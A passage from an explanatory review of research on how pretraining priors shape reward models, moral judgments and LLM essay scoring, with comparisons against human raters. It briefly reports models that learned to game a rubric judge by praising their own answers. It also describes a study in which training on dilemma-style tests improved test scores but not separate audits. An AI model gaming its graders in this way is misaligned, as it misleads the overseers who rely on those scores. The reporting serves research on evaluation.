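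Llama-based models ranked words about agency (individual achievement and freedom) higher than Gemma-based models did, and words about communion (relationships with other people) lower. The differences were moderate (d = 0.40 to 0.43). When one developer trained a Gemma and a Llama model on the same preference data, the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama model to variations of "Freedom".

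These preferences are relative, because even the Llama-based models ranked more communion words than agency words at the top. Their ten highest-scoring words included, on average, 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency, compared with five and zero for the Gemma-based models.

Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to each word as an answer, before any preference training. They then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing.

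They also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely overcome it. Even then, reward models built on Qwen still differed from those built on Gemma and Llama. Another team's Gemma and Llama models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities, which may have preserved its biases too.

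These 100,000 preference pairs weren't about love and freedom. If one in a thousand had some bearing on them, only 100 would be relevant. Comparing the full set with the 70 pairs that were enough for a rubric therefore doesn't show that changing a model's values takes over a thousand times as much data as drawing on values it already has. A developer who deliberately collected pairs about agency and communion might close the gap with far fewer, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

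The result does show that a large dataset can leave important questions open, and that pretraining then determines the answers. A developer might never notice, because two reward models can do equally well on a benchmark of ordinary requests and still score answers about what matters most in life differently. Similarly, essay raters who train on only one topic might agree perfectly during training, then diverge on a new topic where their old habits differ.

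### Moral knowledge before preference training

Agency and communion are only two dimensions of value. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked inside seven pretrained models for five moral concerns that some psychologists consider basic: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also examined versions of these models trained further to follow instructions.

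The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios per moral concern and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers, at the end of each one. They subtracted the average activity for other scenarios from the average for loyalty scenarios, for example, to get a "loyalty direction". They then fed the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without showing the labels, and measured how strongly each post activated each direction.

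All five concerns were distinguishable in all seven pretrained models, but some of the differences were small. In the weakest cases, a post about a concern would score higher on that concern's direction than a comparison post only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yu and colleagues also report results from the layer of each model where the separation was greatest, so the results look somewhat better than they would at a typical layer.

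These distinctions existed before further training, which made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B but made all five concerns less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. The models also seem to use the distinctions. When the researchers strengthened the direction for one concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily toward that concern in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern.

Yu and colleagues needed labelled scenarios to find the directions. Their work shows that a small number of labels can locate moral distinctions that pretraining has already produced. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) tried to elicit moral judgments without human labels.

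The experiment used an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It starts by randomly labelling a few moral claims true or false, for example "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." It then proposes a label for another claim or a change to an existing label. A set of labels scores well if the pretrained model can predict each label from the others, and it loses points for contradictions, such as calling A better than B and B better than A. The algorithm normally keeps a change that raises the score, but occasionally accepts one that lowers it so that it doesn't get stuck.

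For all four models, the resulting labels matched people's judgments at least 81% of the time on a sample from Norm Bank, a large collection of everyday moral judgments. The labels were more accurate than the answers of ordinary chat versions of the same models, even when those versions were given many labelled examples. Fine-tuning a model on these labels worked about as well as fine-tuning it on human labels.

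Results on a second benchmark, ETHICS, depended on the type of judgment. For Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised accuracy from 65% to 86% on common-sense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, which ask for the more pleasant of two experiences. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B reached 82% on the utilitarian questions.

Such a method can't distinguish right labels from wrong ones just by checking for contradictions, because a perfectly consistent set usually stays consistent when every label is reversed. This is the mirror-image problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Presumably the pretrained model favors the right labels because people's sincere moral judgments are much more common in its training text than reversed ones, which makes them easier to predict. The learner in the earlier example had to trust its trainer before it could learn anything from the trainer's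 choices, and pretraining supplies something similar to that trust here.

Training without human labels still involves human supervision, because pretraining text is full of people praising, blaming and explaining themselves, much like the thousands of corrections and approvals a child hears at home. Both benchmarks are public and draw partly on Reddit, so the models may also have seen some of the questions and answers. ETHICS leaves out ambiguous cases, so it mostly covers moral questions on which its annotators agreed.

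Alizadeh and colleagues note that the method seems to work only for concepts already prominent in the pretrained model. It might recover the judgment that cruelty is wrong, but it could hardly recover the fact that Facebook once protected white men from hate speech but not black children, so a company that wants a model to follow its own rules still has to specify them.

### From judging to acting

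A model that judges responses well may still write poor ones. In most of the experiments above, a model chose between responses or labelled claims, so its score measured knowledge of the criteria. Changing what a model writes usually takes another round of training.

Xie and colleagues carried out this extra step by using a judge with their rubric to label new pairs of responses, then training a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the labels. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers with those of an older version of GPT-4, the trained model won 57.0% of the time after adjustment for style, up from 42.8% before training. The same kind of training with labels from a conventional reward model reached 50.3%. Without the adjustment, the model trained on the conventional labels did slightly better (55.1% against 54.2%), so the rubric's advantage was that the model trained with it relied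 less on style to win.

The 70 human-labelled pairs helped make the judge, and the judge's labels then changed the other model's behaviour. Kawabata and Sugawara used 20,000 machine-labelled pairs for the equivalent step. Machine labels are inexpensive, but they are still training data, and a comparison with human raters should count them if the aim is to change behaviour. A rater's qualifying exam tests only judgment, so essay raters, for example, do not have to write good essays.

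A rubric that works well for judging can also fail once a model trains to satisfy it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) mention models that learned to praise their own answers, adding lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant". This sometimes convinced the judge that the advice was relevant. The rubric's writers hadn't thought to penalise self-praise because ordinary responses seldom contained it.

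Rezaei and colleagues keep adding to the rubric during training. Another language model compares responses from the model in training with those from an earlier version, and turns any differences the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics, even though people had written those rubrics separately for each prompt, with an average of 10 criteria for general questions and 18 for expert ones. So supervision can't all come at the start of training, because the model begins to produce responses that nobody had anticipated.

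### Reasons and cases

A model may also behave well only in situations like the ones it trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) compared several ways of improving the behaviour of older Claude models. One test put the model into fictional dilemmas where it might misbehave. The most obvious method was to train the model on similar dilemmas. This improved its score on that test, but the model did no better in separate audits.

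Other kinds of training improved behaviour even in situations unlike the training data. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The people it advised faced the dilemmas, so the model wasn't simply copying answers to similar questions. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well.

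One possible explanation is that reasons reduce the number of rules that fit the training data. A model that sees only good behaviour in fictional dilemmas could learn to behave well in general or just in that kind of story, because every example fits both rules. But an explanation of why deception is wrong applies wherever the model might deceive someone.

Adding more cases of the same kind may make the problem worse. Nichols and colleagues' size principle implies that examples from only one setting favour the narrow rule. If a learner expects that half the examples would come from other settings under the broad rule, ten examples from a single setting favour the narrow rule by 1,024 to one. Language models don't necessarily learn this way, but the calculation shows why a rational learner could pass the test and still fail the audit.

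The comparison doesn't prove that the reasons made the difference. Advice, documents and stories also differ from test cases in subject matter and format, and variety alone might help a model generalise. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would have to train two models on the same cases and give explanations to only one.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Pretraining may give a model most of what it needs to recognise good behaviour, but developers still can't count on a modest amount of further training to make the model behave well in every context.

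## People and models learning the same scoring task

In essay scoring, researchers can test people and models against the same reference scores. They can count how many scored examples each model received, but this is harder to do for people, because most studies recruit experienced scorers.

### Engines that measured proxies

The first scoring engines had no pretraining. Attali and Burstein, in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, explain that they relied on proxies, which are measurable features that tend to accompany qualities such as fluency or good word choice. Regression then found the weights that best predicted human scores. With invented weights, a very small engine might use

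score = 1 + 0.6 × (hundreds of words) − 0.2 × (errors per hundred words)

The scoring engine gives a 3 to a 400-word essay with two errors per hundred words. If the student pads it to 600 words at the same error rate, the score rises to 4.2, even if the extra words add nothing. The engine's scores could still agree well with human raters' scores, as long as students who write more also tend to write better.

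Developers typically fitted these formulas to a few hundred essays on one question, scored by as many people as possible. Ben-Simon and Bennett, in *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring*, report that developers usually repeated this process for every question. Attali's human trainees practised on 20 essays. The second version of e-rater, the engine built by ETS, had less to learn because it used a small, fixed set of features. Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, in *Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring*, add that experts could use their prior knowledge to set the weights themselves, for example by making organisation count twice as much as spelling.

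An engine also learns its raters' mistakes. If everyone who scored the training essays was half a point too harsh, the constant in the formula above would fall from 1 to 0.5. If they overrated long essays, the weight on length would rise. Using data from a large writing assessment, Wind, Wolfe and colleagues (2018) found in *The Influence of Rater Effects in Training Sets on the Psychometric Quality* that engines may reproduce such effects. Testing the engine against more scores from the same raters wouldn't reveal these mistakes.

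*Findings from the 2011 West Virginia Online Writing Scoring Comparability Study* (Hixson and Rhudy, 2012) describes how 43 educators trained to match the state's scoring engine, using ten papers and a discussion of each. The engine had itself learned from essays that people scored in 2008. Educators who matched it well on the training papers later agreed with it about as often as people agreed with each other. Ten papers may have been enough for them because the engine's standard originally came from people. But Hixson and Rhudy think ten papers are probably too few to make anyone an expert, and the result leaves out the educators who matched the engine poorly. The educators could also have picked up any bias the 2008 scorers had through the engine.

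### The same labels with different priors

Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, compared several kinds of learner on ten science and reading questions. The answers were one to five sentences long and came from a public collection of US schoolchildren's work. GPT-4.1 received the rubric and ten random examples of each score, 30 to 40 in all. The other models trained on more than 1,000 scored answers per question. The last column gives the average quadratic weighted kappa.

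| Learner | Scored answers per question | Main prior | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | Not reported | Schooling and scorer training | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 30–40 | Very large general pretraining | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with the rubric | 1,024–1,459 | Large general pretraining | 0.78 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 1,024–1,459 | Much smaller pretraining | 0.75 |
| AutoSAS, an older engine | 1,024–1,459 | Features its designers chose | 0.56 |

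Llama, BERT and AutoSAS learned from the same answers, so the labels can't explain why Llama did so much better than AutoSAS. Pretraining is the most obvious explanation, although the models also differ in size and design. GPT-4.1 beat AutoSAS with about a thirtieth of the labels, so a strong prior can make up for having over a thousand fewer scored answers, at least when compared with an engine that starts with little knowledge of language.

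But GPT-4.1's prior knowledge didn't make up for its lack of the labels that Llama and BERT were trained on. The gap was widest on a literature question that asked students to identify a character trait and support it with evidence. Human scorers reached a kappa of 0.96 on it, the fine-tuned Llama 0.72 and GPT-4.1 0.34.

In Kim and colleagues' own scoring method, GPT-4.1 read unscored answers and listed 15 statements that students often made. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checked which statements each answer contained. Human scores were used only in the last step, to fit a regression that estimated how much each statement was worth. The average kappa was 0.72. The language models could evidently find much of the relevant content without seeing any scores, and needed the scores mainly to learn how much credit that content earned. This may be what GPT-4.1 was missing when it was simply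 asked for a score, though some of the gain may come from the method's many more checks per answer.

Kim and colleagues didn't try training sets smaller than 1,000 answers, so the table doesn't show that Llama needed that many. *The effects of data size on Automated Essay Scoring engines* (2021) points out that the standard ways of collecting training data date from feature-based engines. The human figure comes from an earlier study, with no count of the examples those scorers had seen.

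### Trouble with partly correct answers

*Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing information about the human scorer. High-school students explained in Hebrew why smoking or anaemia makes exercise harder. The rubric listed ten points that an answer could make or miss, and a biology education expert set the reference scores. The researchers counted how many of the ten points other scorers judged differently from the expert. The table averages the results over the two questions.

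| Scorer | Scored examples | Main prior | Errors on answers that made 4–7 points | Errors on perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | About 160 answers | Expertise in biology education | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DictaBERT, fine-tuned | 669 answers | Pretraining on Hebrew | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 per rubric point | General pretraining | 2.5 | Under 0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 10 per rubric point | General pretraining | 2.4 | 0.1 |
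| GPT-4o | 2 per rubric point | General pretraining | 3.1 | Under 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 per rubric point | General pretraining | 2.7 | 1.1 |

Two examples per rubric point were enough for GPT-4o to score perfect answers almost without error. It was also fairly accurate on answers that made one point or none. On answers between these extremes, the GPT models misjudged about a quarter of the rubric points.

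Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. Suppose a scorer can tell how many points an answer deserves but has to guess which ones. The scorer would make no errors on a perfect answer and an average of five errors on an answer that made five points. The GPT models did much better than that, so they were scoring individual points. But a general impression is a much better guide to very strong or very weak answers than to those in the middle. For example, one of the rubric's points concerned changes in the rate or amount of energy production. If a student writes only that smokers "have no energy", the scorer must decide whether that is close enough, and ten examples may not include a similar case. The second expert shows that such answers can be scored consistently.

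More examples improved GPT-4o's results up to a point, but it did about equally well with six, eight and ten examples. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-4o. Claude was inconsistent, scoring best of the language models on the smoking question but crediting answers that made no points on the anaemia question with an average of 5.6. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues used prompts developed for GPT-4o, so Claude might have done better with other wording.

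The human expert had more supervision than the language models. A few years earlier, the expert had scored about 5% of the 669 students' work jointly with the colleague who set the reference scores, and another 130 students' answers independently. The expert also had a short recap before the new test. The expert practised on about a quarter as many answers as the classifier and reached much better agreement. Nobody gave GPT-5.2 the same 160 answers and a conversation about them, so we can't tell from the study whether a language model would learn less from them than a person would.

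### Examples that come with reasons

Explaining the examples may help models more than adding to their number. Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on stories that pupils wrote for a state assessment. Every prompt contained the question and the rubric. A more structured version also set out what the score was meant to measure and what counted as evidence for it. When that version included anchors, one for each score from 0 to 4, each came with an analysis of why it had earned its score. These are the weighted kappas for 500 responses per grade:

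| | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Plain prompt with scored examples | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Structured prompt | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Structured prompt with five explained anchors | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Two human raters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Examples added about 0.07 to the plain prompt and 0.14 to the structured one. The written reasons are a plausible cause of the difference, but Xiong and colleagues may also have chosen the anchor examples for the structured prompt more carefully. They didn't test that prompt with anchors that lacked written reasons.

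The model matched the reference score on 60% to 79% of responses, depending on the prompt, while the human raters gave identical scores 91% of the time. The model gave too many 2s under every prompt. Asking it to reason step by step without the extra structure made this worse: it gave a 2 to about 59% of responses, when only 20% deserved one.

### Moving to new questions

Older essay-scoring engines needed new essays for each question, but a pretrained model may be able to reuse what it learned from other questions. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-27B on 480 TOEFL essays from two questions. The training data included the rubric and each essay's score, but no explanation of the scores. Gayed then tested the model on 12,100 essays from eight other questions.

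The test essays were rated only low, medium or high. The model gave the right rating 78% of the time, while calling every essay medium would have been right 54% of the time. Its weighted kappa was 0.70 overall and between 0.68 and 0.73 on every question. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it something about how TOEFL raters use their scale, and this carried over to new topics. However, all ten questions asked for the same kind of opinion essay, so the result may not hold for a story or a lab report.

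In an earlier test, the same kind of model reached 0.83 after training on just 120 essays. In that test, the essays answered the same two questions as the training essays, and Gayed compared exact scores instead of three broad ratings, so the drop to 0.70 doesn't measure the effect of changing questions alone.

Despite the high agreement, the model gave speakers of European languages 0.2 to 0.3 points more on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese whose essays had the same human rating. The mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain this. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote almost equal numbers of those essays, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their rating and Spanish speakers above it. The three broad ratings may hide real differences in quality, or the model's scores may depend on habits of phrasing that the rubric doesn't penalise,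 but Gayed's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Models that rank alike and score differently

Language models' agreement with human essay raters varies widely in published results. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found weighted kappas from 0.00 to 0.97. Many were below 0.70, the minimum testing organisations often look for. In one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the prompt and the essays. An average across such studies would mean very little, and the review didn't calculate one.

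Some of the disagreement arises because some raters score more harshly than others. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) gave 12 models a rubric but no scored examples and had them score 977 Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. The models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below them.

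On four sets of English essays, the models' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while two human raters differed by about 1%. The raters had trained for the task, but the models had only read a rubric, so this isn't quite a comparison of models with people. People who had never seen a scored essay might differ a lot too.

A few scored essays correct much of the severity. Sunkavalli adjusted each model by its average difference from the human scores on a small sample:

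| Scored essays used | Typical error on other essays (points out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 191 |
| 10 | 167 |
| 30 | 162 |
| 100 | 160 |

Ten essays gave over three-quarters of the improvement that 100 did, because there was only one number to learn. With errors of around 160 points on individual essays, an estimate of that number averaged over ten essays is typically off by 160/√10, or about 51 points. Combining the two errors gives √(160² + 51²), or 168, almost exactly the measured result. More essays can reduce only the 51-point error. The 160-point error comes from disagreement about particular essays and from noise in both sets of scores.

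Those remaining errors matter near a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% but wrongly passed another 16%.

Models also do better when they don't have to use the scale. In Shibata and Miyamura (2025), *LCES*, GPT-4o's direct scores for a set of US school essays had an average kappa of 0.51. When it chose the better essay in each of 5,000 pairs, and a small network turned the choices into scores, the kappa rose to 0.65. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.19 to 0.67. Neither method used human scores. The models were apparently better at comparing essays than at scoring them, which is also how Attali explained the quick progress of human trainees. The objection to comparative judgement applies here too, since 5,000 choices are far more judgments than one score per essay.

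### New versions with new standards

Replacing a model with a newer version can change its severity. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores shifted significantly in every pair. They fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 was only 19 points harsher than Opus 4.5. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 could wrongly conclude that its pupils' writing had become much worse.

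Human raters drift too, but they seldom all shift by an eighth of the scale on the same day. Rescoring 20 essays with both versions would usually be enough to detect the four larger changes, while detecting the smallest would take about 100. Sunkavalli reached all the models through a single cloud service, so changes in how the service ran them could have contributed. One model became unavailable partway through the study, after which Sunkavalli could not have rescored essays with it.

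Averaging a model's repeated scores for the same essay made its scoring more stable but hardly more accurate, because the model applied its own standard each time.

Sunkavalli also looked for halo, which occurs when a rater's overall impression of an essay influences the separate scores for grammar, organisation and so on. The planned comparison suggested that models might show more halo than people, but the models had scored Brazilian essays and the people English ones. When Sunkavalli used the same English essays for both, no model showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the effect.

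### What agreement with people can't show

Some of the essays may have been in the models' pretraining data. The US school essays that Sunkavalli and many others used have been public since 2012, and Li and colleagues noticed that agreement tended to be higher on standard public datasets. Sunkavalli tested for memorisation by giving models the first 150 words of an essay and checking whether they could continue it, and none did so suspiciously well. A model could still have learned from discussions of the essays and their scores without being able to recite the essays. Public datasets also tend to have carefully trained human raters, which would raise agreement even without memorisation.

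Errors in the human scores limit how well any scorer can appear to do. On one of Sunkavalli's English sets, two trained raters' scores correlated at only 0.62. If their errors were independent and equally large, even a perfect scorer would correlate with either rater at only √0.62, or about 0.79. The best model reached 0.69, so it agreed with a human rater better than the other human did, but it could still be far from perfect. The Brazilian reference scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and Sunkavalli had no second human score to measure their error.

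Shared bias, by contrast, raises agreement. If human raters favour length, as Attali's experienced raters may have, a model that also favours length will match them more often, whether it learned to do so from their scores or in pretraining. Researchers could test for this bias by padding essays with empty sentences and checking whether the scores rise.

### Data efficiency when priors differ

These studies show that label counts are a poor guide to learning efficiency when learners' prior knowledge differs greatly. GPT-4.1 outperformed AutoSAS with far fewer labels, and the second biology expert outperformed the classifier after practising on far fewer answers, but both started with knowledge that AutoSAS and the classifier lacked. For the same learner, more supervision usually helps, but unevenly. Ten essays can correct most of a model's severity, while the fine-tuned classifier's results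 suggest that judgments about partly correct answers keep improving with hundreds of labels.

There is no good estimate of whether people or language models need fewer examples when their priors are similar. The human scorers had experience that the studies either didn't count or didn't give to the models. The newest closed models in these comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer their makers' best. Later models may do better, though Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human scores less than Sonnet 4.5 did.

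A fairer test would repeat Attali's experiment with both novices and models. Both would get the same scoring guide, 20 essays and feedback after each essay, then score 100 new essays that had never been public. Attali kept the 18 best of 48 trainees, so to make the selection match, the researchers would need either to keep every novice or to try 48 versions of the model's instructions and keep the best 18.
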